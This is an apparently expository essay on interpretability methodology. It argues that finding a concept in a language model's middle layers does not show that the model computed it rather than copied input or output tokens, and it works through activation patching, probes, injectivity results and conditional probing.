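# Layer Depth as Evidence That a Language Model Computes a Concept Rather Than Copies Tokens

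## Layers, activations and the difference between computing and copying

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all are transformers, which process text through a stack of steps called layers. A mid-sized model has a few dozen layers, and each passes only long lists of numbers to the next. Researchers study these numbers to explain a model's output, and often find patterns that correlate with a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the country where a city lies. They also record the depth at which a pattern appears, meaning how far along the stack that layer is.

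Finding a concept in a network's middle layers does not by itself show that the network computed it, because the same pattern can appear when the network has merely carried a word along. Arguments for computation tend to rely on depth because the middle layers are far from both the input words and the output word, and their conclusion may still be right.

### From tokens to a prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Each token has a position in the prompt, and an embedding layer replaces each token with a vector of d numbers. Training fixes one vector for each vocabulary entry, so "Dallas" (treated here as one token) starts out as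 the same list of numbers in every sentence.

From there on, each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the vector at position i after layer j as h_i^(j), and the update as

h_i^(j) = h_i^(j-1) + f_j(h_1^(j-1), ..., h_i^(j-1))

The first term on the right is the old vector, unchanged. The second is the contribution of layer j, which depends only on the vectors at position i and earlier positions. The function f_j consists of attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current vector. The feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang,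 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which the attention output is added to the stream first and the feed-forward block works on the sum. In the Dallas prompt, the last position holds the word "is", and information about Dallas can reach it only through attention.

This picture of a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Loopback Transformer* (2026) writes the vector at any depth as the original embedding plus the sum of all updates so far, so the input word's embedding is still a term in the sum at layer 20. A later layer can, but need not, cancel an earlier layer's update by adding the opposite vector. The claim in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) that the additive structure ensures the preservation of information is therefore too strong.

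After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector at the last position (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U LN(h_n^(L))), where n is the last position

So the prediction hangs on a single vector, whatever the length of the prompt.

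*GHC* (2026) reports that several new large models use a simplified variant of hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams at each position (typically no more than four). In such a model, "the vector at layer j" is several vectors. The Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models used in much of this research have a single stream.

### Reading an activation and replacing it

The vector at one position after one layer is an activation, and there are two common ways of finding out what it carries.

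A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. To look for information about which state a city is in, a researcher would run the model on many prompts about cities, save the activation at a chosen layer and position for each prompt, and label it with the correct state. The researcher would then train the probe on some of these labelled activations and test it on the others. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) defines a probe as a function from activations to probabilities over a set of labels, and counts it as successful when its average loss on unseen inputs falls below a threshold. The model plays no part in training the probe, which is why Bau Lab's *Tutorial* lists it as a fallacy to infer from high probe accuracy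 that the model uses the information.

Activation patching changes the model's processing instead of only observing it. Following the recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out, one picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say the Dallas prompt and the same sentence with "Oakland". The model first processes the Oakland prompt, and the researcher saves its activations; this is the source run. Then the model processes the Dallas prompt, the base run, except that at one layer j and one position i the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one:

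h_i^(j)(base) ← h_i^(j)(source)

The remaining layers then run on the patched activations, and the researcher measures the output, for instance the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento". Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the swap changes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the overwritten run the destination, while Dumas and colleagues call it the target. Patching traces only the difference between the prompts. Both prompts are in English, state a fact and call for a capital, so the patch cannot locate the parts of the model that handle these shared features. The choice of source prompt also matters when the aim is to validate a whole mechanism.

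### What a successful patch leaves open

Suppose the patch works and the model, with "Dallas" in its prompt, outputs "Sacramento". What was in the vector?

The vector may still have carried the word "Oakland", in which case the later layers found the state and then its capital. This is input copying, where a result arises because an activation still holds the identity of the input tokens. Or the vector may already have carried "Sacramento", and the later layers only passed it to the output. This is output copying, where the activation holds the word the model is about to write. The possibility of interest is that the vector carried California, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. All three possibilities give the same output. At the two ends of the network, the architecture guarantees that a suitable patch succeeds, whatever the model has learned.

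A probe can also learn the association itself. If the activations encode only the word "Oakland", a classifier trained on enough labelled cities can still map it to "California". High accuracy then reflects the probe's training at least as much as it reflects the model.

Lindsey and colleagues got further by changing selected features instead of swapping a whole vector. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for part of the model, built from 30 million features, each of which is active on only a few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. On the Dallas prompt, they found a group of features for Texas. When they suppressed that group in the original model and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Copying explains this result poorly, because the features they changed represented states rather than cities or capitals. Suppressing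 the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital. However, the model also had a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The argument from the middle layers

Most claims about depth have less support than this. The usual argument is that the first layers hold the input and the last layers hold the output, so the network must have computed whatever is found in between.

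People understandably find the argument from depth convincing, because the rough picture behind it has a good deal of support. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) summarises evidence that early layers tend to carry local, surface-level information and later layers more abstract, contextual information. *Capsule Lens* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, concepts tied to particular words become harder to separate with depth, in line with earlier work on word identity. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the names and spacing in computer code so that it broke into different tokens, then compared the activations before and after. Their similarity was close to zero at the input layer, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped again at the end. *A Survey on the Linear Representation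 Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which probing for sentiment and steering it work best in middle layers.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a layer produces a concept because the concept is strongest there. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes this inference when it uses probe scores at each layer to identify where concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness emerge. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses the inference as a premise when its check of machine-written explanations marks a claim about the early layers as verified because it reflects "a well-established general principle". Such a check is unlikely to find cases where the principle fails.

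The middle layers are not reliably free of information about the input and output words either. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B to detect the concept of ambition in short texts. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 87% accuracy. This approach failed on longer texts, and the study concludes that the model's computation is necessary there. On passages of a few sentences, though, a probe can score well without any computation by the model. Activations also vary far more with the input word than with more abstract properties. According to *Everyone Was Right* (2026), the identity of the word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation in a token's activation and its word class for 1% to 3%, with most of the rest specific to the context.

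Features for output words also appear well before the last layers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted features in Gemma-3-4B and found that up to layers 15 to 17 they mostly concern the current and previous tokens. The number of features specific to the next word then rises from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The model has 34 layers, so this rise starts about halfway through, where the argument needs layers that are tied to neither input nor output words.

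Depth also means little without a token position, because the same concept in the same model can look early or late depending on where one patches the activations. Dumas and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, translate single words. When they overwrote the activations at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards, the new concept appeared in the output if the chosen layer was between 0 and 15. When they patched one layer at a time at the last position of the prompt, the new concept appeared only from about layer 16 on.

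### A working definition of a computed concept

To test whether a network has computed a concept, one needs to fix what would count. A computed concept, as the term applies here, is a representation that meets three conditions:

1. The network forms it, so that it is not already there for the taking in the input embeddings.
2. It stays the same when different words express the concept.
3. Later layers use it.

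This is a working definition, chosen because it separates computing from copying. It does not settle what concepts are, and a representation can meet each condition to different degrees. Any finding also applies only to a particular model, location, dataset and way of defining the concept. Lee and colleagues insist on this limit for claims about representations in general. Their best example is a model trained on games of Othello, where simple probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

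The second condition relies on Dumas and colleagues' distinction between a concept and the words for it. For example, "cat", "Katze" and "Kater" are all words for the concept CAT. If a vector stays the same when the prompt changes from "cat" to "Katze", it is not just a record of the input token. If it also stays the same when the required answer changes language, it is not just a record of the output token either.

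The philosopher Harding proposes three criteria for a related question, when part of a network represents something. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. *Information* means that the activations carry information about the property. *Use* means that the system uses that information in its task. *Misrepresentation* means that the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly. Harding's example of an error is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb.

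The definition's third condition is close to Harding's Use. The first asks for more than Information does, and the mathematics shows why. Harding measures information about a property Z in an activation h as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one has the activation. A successful probe guarantees that this quantity is high. But every layer's activations are a function of the input tokens, so a whole layer taken together can never hold more information about the prompt than the embeddings and their order did. What a layer can do is move information to a position that lacked it, or put it into a form that a simple reader can pick up. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to measure the latter: how much a representation adds, for a given family of probes, beyond a baseline. With the input embeddings as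 the baseline, that comes close to the first condition.

Other accounts of representation also don't distinguish computing a concept from copying a token. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman is arguing against the view that language models merely look up memorised answers, and the feature may be an aspect of the input itself, so an activation that stands for the word "Dallas" could meet all four conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and matches accuracy and use to Harding's first two criteria. Leaving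 out the distinction is not a mistake, because these accounts are about whether a state represents something, and a copied word does.

A similar difficulty arises when testing whether the model uses a property. In Harding's test, one alters an activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give the same predictions as before, and then checks whether the output gets worse. Suppose the property is the state, Texas, and the activation also encodes the city, Dallas. If a probe that infers the state from the city counts as plausible, no alteration can remove the state and leave the city intact. Harding concedes that the requirement to leave everything else unchanged is demanding and that in practice one would relax it. Prompts with ambiguous city names can also help. There is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine, so when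 the rest of the prompt determines which one is meant, the name alone doesn't determine the state.

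## What the architecture settles in advance about the first and last layers

A patching sweep makes the same swap at each layer, one layer at a time, and plots how much the output changes. A transformer's design determines two points on that plot, so a researcher can fill them in before running the model.

### The two fixed end points

At the bottom of the stack, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector that enters the first layer as

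h_i^(0) = emb(x_i) + pos(i)

where emb(x_i) is the stored vector for the token at position i, and pos(i) is a vector that marks the position. (Many newer models handle position inside attention, which leaves only the embedding.) "Oakland" and "Dallas" occupy the same position in their prompts, so overwriting one vector with the other has exactly the effect of typing "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Every later step is a fixed function of these vectors. The patched run is therefore the run on the edited prompt, and whatever depends on the city changes with it, from the state and its capital to the number of letters in the name.

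*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes editing a token in the input from replacing a vector inside the network, because an edit tests whether the output is sensitive to the token but doesn't identify where or how the model uses it. Before the first layer, the two interventions are the same, so replacing a vector there can't show more than an edit can.

At the top of the stack, the prediction depends only on h_n^(L), the last layer's vector at the final position. If a researcher overwrites that vector with the one from the source run, nothing from the base run remains in the formula, and the model outputs the source run's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The base prompt could be a recipe. (The guarantee covers only one token. No other position reads the last layer's vectors, so the model computes the token after that from the base prompt again.)

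Neither success requires an intermediate concept. A model that had memorised "Dallas, Austin" and "Oakland, Sacramento" as word pairs, without representing any state, would give the same results at the first and last layers. So would a network with random weights, though the patch would reproduce nonsense output.

The same reasoning determines the result at every layer in some sweeps, because a patch reproduces the source run exactly whenever it covers every position at which the two runs differ. If two prompts differ only in their last token, all earlier positions hold identical vectors in both runs, since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A patch at the last position therefore succeeds 100% of the time at every layer, and the middle layers are no more informative than the first and last. Patching all positions at once has the same problem. For that reason, *Temporal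 Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaces the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

### How the effect moves between positions

For the Dallas and Oakland prompts, one can measure the effect of a patch as

E = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)

where m is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to that of the source run.

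The two prompts differ only in the city. At the city's position, E is 1 before the first layer, because patching there is equivalent to changing the city in the prompt, and 0 after the last, because no layer remains to carry the change to the final position. At the final position, E is 0 before the first layer, because both prompts have "is" there and the patch replaces a vector with an identical one, and 1 after the last. The two curves therefore have to cross somewhere, even in an untrained network, as long as the two prompts give different outputs. Training only affects where they cross and how sharply.

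Published sweeps show this pattern. In language models with edited facts, *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the vector at the last token of the subject mattered mainly in earlier layers, while the vector at the end of the sentence mattered mainly in later ones. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a word, and replaced the vector at a single position with one from a run without the prohibition. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. The effect grew in later layers when the model had obeyed the prohibition, reaching 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

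*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found a similar handover in smaller models that were trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs and write out their reasoning before they answer. The effect of patching a decisive token in the written reasoning faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to change the output. At its strongest, the patch on the reasoning token moved the output about halfway toward that of the source prompt. The prompts also differed elsewhere, such as whether they asked about the sides of a pentagon or a hexagon, so patching one token could not reproduce the source prompt.

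Researchers have long expected the late effect. Meng and colleagues added noise to the name of a subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored single vectors from the clean run. They called the strong effect just before the prediction "unsurprising". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same effect in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They say it is to be expected because the model reads out its prediction there.

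In these experiments, the noise covered every token of the name, so restoring one position before the first layer brings back only one token. Yet in GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 facts, restoring the last token of the name at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points of probability that the noise had removed. When Meng and colleagues also cut off the later feed-forward blocks at that position, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the answer depends on something those blocks compute. The experiment doesn't show whether they produce a concept, the answer word or just a cleaner version of the name.

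The curves cross at roughly the layer where information moves from the city's position to the final position. Below that layer, later layers still read information from the city's position, and above it the final position already holds enough to determine the answer.

The final position may still have held something relevant before the crossing. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped the names in a set of options and then restored single positions from the unswapped run. Restoring the marker tokens before layer 13 had no effect, because the markers picked up information from the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the name tokens worked up to the same point. An early patch can therefore fail because of what later layers do, whatever the patched vector contained. A late patch may succeed because of work done in much earlier layers, since, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching a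 layer also brings along the source run's version of everything that fed into it.

A crossing point also doesn't show what form the information took when it moved. Attention might have brought the word "Oakland", the state or the name of the capital to the final position, which could hold several of these forms in turn. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found something like this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters fill containers with drinks, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer was "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the source story, which reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks.

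Patching the final position after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the vector there already carried the source's answer. Patching it at any layer from 34 to 52 instead produced "beer", the other drink in the base story. At those layers the vector evidently carried a pointer, roughly "the drink mentioned first", which later layers used to look up the answer in the base story. A sweep counting only "tea" as a success would have missed the pointer.

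There can also be a gap between the layers where patching an earlier position works and those where patching a later one works. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed whether one character could watch the other. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither patch had an effect alone, but patching both places together did. They propose that these layers match a pointer at the later tokens against an address in the sentence, so patching only one place leaves the two mismatched. The failure of the separate patches is stronger evidence than the success of the joint patch, because the more positions a patch covers, the closer it comes to replacing everything, which always works.

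### Why presence is weak evidence at any depth

Training a probe at each layer and noting where the concept first appears doesn't avoid these problems. No layer, taken as a whole, can add information about the prompt, so the information the activations hold about which state a city is in can't increase with depth.

One might expect it to fall considerably. Normalisation discards the scale of a vector, and attention blends many vectors into one, so different prompts could end up with the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If r(s) is the last layer's vector at the final position for a prompt s, then with probability one over the random starting weights,

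s ≠ s' implies r(s) ≠ r(s')

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective.

The proof treats the distance between r(s) and r(s') as a function of the model's weights. The standard components of a transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Weights that make the final position attend to the first token where the prompts differ, for example, can give a nonzero distance, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Training doesn't create one, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

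If the final vector identifies the prompt, it also determines every property that the prompt determines. The amount of information about any such property is therefore the same at every layer.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector at the final position, at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions at any layer of several Llama 3 and Qwen models, except that rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. According to von Strauss, distance grows with depth mostly because the vectors get longer, and the separation stays roughly constant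 after correcting for length, so the growth doesn't show that deeper layers hold more information.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the input tokens from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the vector there, then moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors. For longer prompts, the time it needed rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats recovering the input from last-layer vectors as a problem of efficient computation, since only one input fits them.

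*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output, showing that the full list of next-token probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt. The vector that carries "Sacramento" to the output therefore still contains, in principle, the information that the prompt mentioned Oakland. Since the vector contains both words in either case, input and output copying can differ only in which word the remaining layers use.

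The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, and someone could deliberately cause a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss notes that the guarantee also does not cover clipped or low-precision training updates. More importantly, later layers may not be able to use the difference between two vectors. In the test, the final position in Llama-3.1-8B had a distinct vector for every prompt after just one layer, but patches at that position typically start to work only in the middle of a network.

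Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failed probe does not mean the information is missing, and that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation. The first point is right, but the same reasoning makes successful probes less informative. If every layer contains everything about the prompt, we learn nothing new about what layer 20 contains by finding the state there.

How easily information can be extracted changes with depth and depends on what is extracting it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined a small network in which linear maps largely failed to recover a relation in the third layer, while more flexible maps still recovered it. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network, so using more flexible maps doesn't solve the problem. For the third condition of a computed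 concept, use by later layers, the information must be accessible to the rest of the model. Only an intervention can test that, so the problem again depends on patching and the choice of prompts.

### A test whose answer appears in neither run

The answer "beer" was informative because the model would not have given it for either story without the patch. In the Dallas experiment, the source run also answered "Sacramento", so getting that answer after the patch was not informative. It therefore helps to write down what each hypothesis predicts before running a patch.

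A small logical task makes this easy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used inputs of four items, w, x, y and z, with the label

(w = x) = (y = z)

The label is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. Take (B, C, D, D) as the base and (A, A, E, F) as the source. In the base only the second pair matches, and in the source only the first, so both labels are False. Suppose a researcher patches a vector from the source run into the base run.

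| What the vector carried from the source | What the network then works out | Patched output |
|---|---|---|
| The output, False | Nothing further | False |
| The first item, A | (A = C) = (D = D) | False |
| The whole first pair, A and A | (A = A) = (D = D) | True |
| The relation "equal" | True = (D = D) | True |

If the patched network outputs True, its answer appears in neither run, which rules out a copied output and a copied first item. An output of False would be much less useful, because a patch that did nothing would also leave the answer at False.

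But True has other explanations. If the vector carried the source's second pair, the network would evaluate (B = C) = (E = F), which is also True because neither pair matches. A different source, (A, A, F, F), distinguishes the two possibilities, because transferring its first relation gives True and transferring its second gives False. But the correct label for that source is also True, so on its own it couldn't rule out a copied output. With two possible outputs, a single pair of inputs can only sort the hypotheses into two groups, so narrowing them down takes several pairs.

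Tasks with more possible answers help. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) built its prompts so that three proposed mechanisms for retrieving an item from the context each predict a different answer after a patch. But one of them still predicts the source run's own answer, and the paper acknowledges that its dataset can't distinguish the pointer this mechanism would use from a copy of the next token.

No choice of inputs can separate the last two rows of the table. Whether the first pair matches depends only on its two items, so a vector that carries both items always transfers the relation as well. The same is true of cities and states. Suppose the source prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, which is Los Angeles, and the base prompt still asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a patch at the city's position now yields "Sacramento", the vector can't simply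 have carried the source's answer, because neither run gave that answer. It may still have carried only the word "Oakland", from which later layers worked out the state and then its capital. Separating a relation from a full copy of its inputs requires looking inside the vector, as Geiger and colleagues did when they searched their network's representation of the relation for the identity of the first item.

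## What probes read at each layer, and the controls they need

The expectation that early layers hold words and later layers hold meaning comes largely from experiments on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for various linguistic properties and compared the depths of the layers that helped predict each one. The properties appeared in roughly the order in which older language software processed them: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then meaning, such as who did what to whom.

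Researchers still cite this result when they interpret a peak in a newer model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The direction worked best at 56% to 70% of the depth, which they interpret as a transition from syntactic to semantic encoding. But the shallowest setting they tried was 60%, which rounds down to layer 9 (56%) in a 16-layer model, so their curves omit the first half of the network, where a syntactic stage would be expected.

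A probe also needs labelled examples, unlike the logit lens and verbalizers, which turn an activation directly into words. The words in those examples tend to correlate with the labels, so interpreting a probe's curve across layers requires knowing how much of it the input words alone would produce.

### Word identity and meaning in current models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether activations group texts by their wording or by their meaning. Each test item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares nearly all the anchor's words but means the opposite. For example, the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building".

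At each layer, every text gets one vector, which is either the average over its tokens or the vector at its last token. Rizwan and colleagues scale these vectors to length 1 and measure the distance δ between them. The success rate at layer ℓ over a set D of triplets (a, p, d) is

SR_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ δ_ℓ(a, p) < min{ δ_ℓ(a, d), δ_ℓ(p, d) } ]

where 1[...] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A layer succeeds on a triplet only if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest of the three pairs. With random distances, this would happen one time in three.

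The test covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both before and after instruction tuning, and two text-embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. It used 125,000 triplets of short factual prompts and 4,752 triplets of image captions. With averaged vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while with last-token vectors it stagnated or rose slowly there. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and on the captions many errors persisted up to the top layers. The two embedding models were almost perfect on the factual prompts, but they also had trouble with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

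Rizwan and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to name the input token at a position. The probe applies a linear map to the activation and picks the token whose input embedding is most similar to the result. Its accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Performance on sentence classification and retrieval also dropped in the middle, though reranking stayed flat and clustering generally improved with depth. The researchers place this weak region at about 40% to 60% of the depth.

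Errors from word overlap were worst in the middle layers, where the words were hardest to identify. If those layers had replaced words with meaning, meaning should have been strongest there. The two measurements are compatible because the wording can still determine which vectors lie close together even when a token is hard to identify.

The triplet test can also mislead, though, because a model that fails it at half depth may still represent the meaning there. The test compares distances between whole vectors, which reflect whatever varies most, and a later layer can use a small component that hardly affects those distances. Lee and colleagues cite work in which probes for dates and places plateau about halfway through the network. Both results can hold for the same layers, since such a probe needs only a few directions within the vector.

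Overlap in wording also affects how editing a model changes its other predictions. Rizwan and colleagues edited single facts in a model's weights and then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6% of prompts that shared wording with the prompt for the edited fact and 49.3% of those that did not.

An earlier study, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), found a steadier decline in how accurately probes identify words. It covered 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. For each word, one probe predicted the lexeme (*walk* for "walked") and another predicted the inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes for the lexeme started at 80% to 100% accuracy and got worse with depth, most in BERT and its relatives. In Turkish, where words take many forms, their accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Probes for inflection stayed near 90% to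 100% at every layer in English.

Both studies find that a word's identity is easiest to read in the early layers, but only Rizwan and colleagues found a partial recovery after the middle layers. The studies used different probes, one that compares activations with the model's whole table of input embeddings and one that learns its classes from a corpus. Li and Subramani note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so task difficulty could explain part of the gap between their lexeme and inflection curves. The inflection curve is high from the first layers on, so it doesn't show where the model works out inflection, or whether it needs to.

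### What the words predict on their own

Suppose a probe has to name the part of speech of 1,000 words in running text. Of these, 800 only ever have one part of speech. The other 200 are ambiguous, like "walk", and guessing the more common use is right for 120 of them. A table of each word's most common part of speech would then get 920 right, or 92%, without any context. A probe at layer 12 that also scores 92% may have learned such a table and be using the activation only to identify the word.

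A classifier can sometimes recover a concept from the input alone. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) studied a model that processes numbers in base 8, and trained the same kind of classifier it used as a probe directly on the raw input digits. This classifier recovered the remainder after division by 16 with 100% accuracy, because the last digit and the parity of the one before it determine that remainder. Accuracy from the raw digits was only 60.7% for the leading digit of a function that combines several digits of the number, and for that target the trained network did beat an untrained one.

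Probes find almost every property when many properties depend on the same few tokens. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) decoded 89% of the 1,620 cases it examined in three language models doing arithmetic. The directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts were functions of the same digits.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that merely memorise. In Li and Subramani's version, each word form gets a random label, so that every "walked" might be a 7 and every "jumped" a 2. They train an identical probe on these labels and calculate its selectivity at layer ℓ:

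Sel_ℓ = Acc_ℓ(real labels) − Acc_ℓ(random labels)

Only the word's identity can predict a random label, so the second term measures how well this probe can learn a word-to-label table from this layer. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. For the lexeme, it was close to zero at every depth, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the high early accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. However, the probe has to identify the word to predict either its lexeme or its random label, so selectivity could be near zero even at a layer that perfectly preserves its input.

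Small neural network probes predicted the lexeme more accurately than linear probes did, but they were less selective. Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be, and the disagreement is sharper for the alignment maps they use in patching.

High selectivity shows that the activations have structure that many words share, but it does not show that any layer created that structure. The real labels may be easier to learn than random ones because the embedding table already places "walked" near "jumped".

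### Subtracting what the embeddings already give

*Conditional probing* points out that the obvious remedy, running the same probe on the input embeddings and subtracting its score, can hide the information one is looking for. In the example above, suppose the vector at layer 12 has lost the identity of the word but has resolved every ambiguous case from context. The probe gets all 200 ambiguous words right, but it can only guess at the other 800 and might get 200 of those right. Its score would then be 40%, 52 points below the table's, even though the layer holds the information from context that the table lacks.

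The solution is to give the embedding to both probes. If B is the embedding and h the activation, the gain is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The first probe receives the embedding and the activation side by side, and the second receives the embedding and a row of zeros. In the example, the first can reach 100% and the second 92%, so we attribute the 8-point difference to the layer.

Behind this lies a theory of usable information. One fixes a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear classifiers, and defines the uncertainty about a property Y given some input R as

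H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f(R)(Y) ]

This is the average loss of the best probe in the family. The usable information that h adds to B is then

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

V-information measures how much a layer's activations help probes from a family V predict a concept. If V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information. When V is restricted, V-information can grow from one layer to the next, because a later layer can put the same information in a form the probes can use. Similarly, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text.

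Conditioning on the embedding can change the depth profile. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. *Conditional probing* found that only the part already available in the embedding decays, while the rest persists into much deeper layers. In ELMo, an older network with two context-sensitive layers, conditioning reduced the drop from the first layer to the second from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

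In these experiments, B holds only the word at the position under study, so information that attention has copied from a neighbouring word still counts as a gain. For example, a copied "the" makes a noun more likely. The problem is worse at the end of a prompt. In the Dallas prompt, conditioning on the final "is" does not rule out a copy of "Dallas".

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows how widely such copies spread. Shalev Merin made ten versions of each maths word problem, differing only in one digit. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe could read that digit with only 12% to 27% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Shalev Merin then subtracted the average of the ten versions from each vector, which removes everything they share. A probe on what remained reached 79% to 88% on average in three models and 92% to 97% in a fourth. In that fourth model, a probe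 could read even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence with 99% to 100% accuracy. So an ordinary probe can miss a token that has left a clear trace, and a successful probe for a sum may only be using copies of the two numbers.

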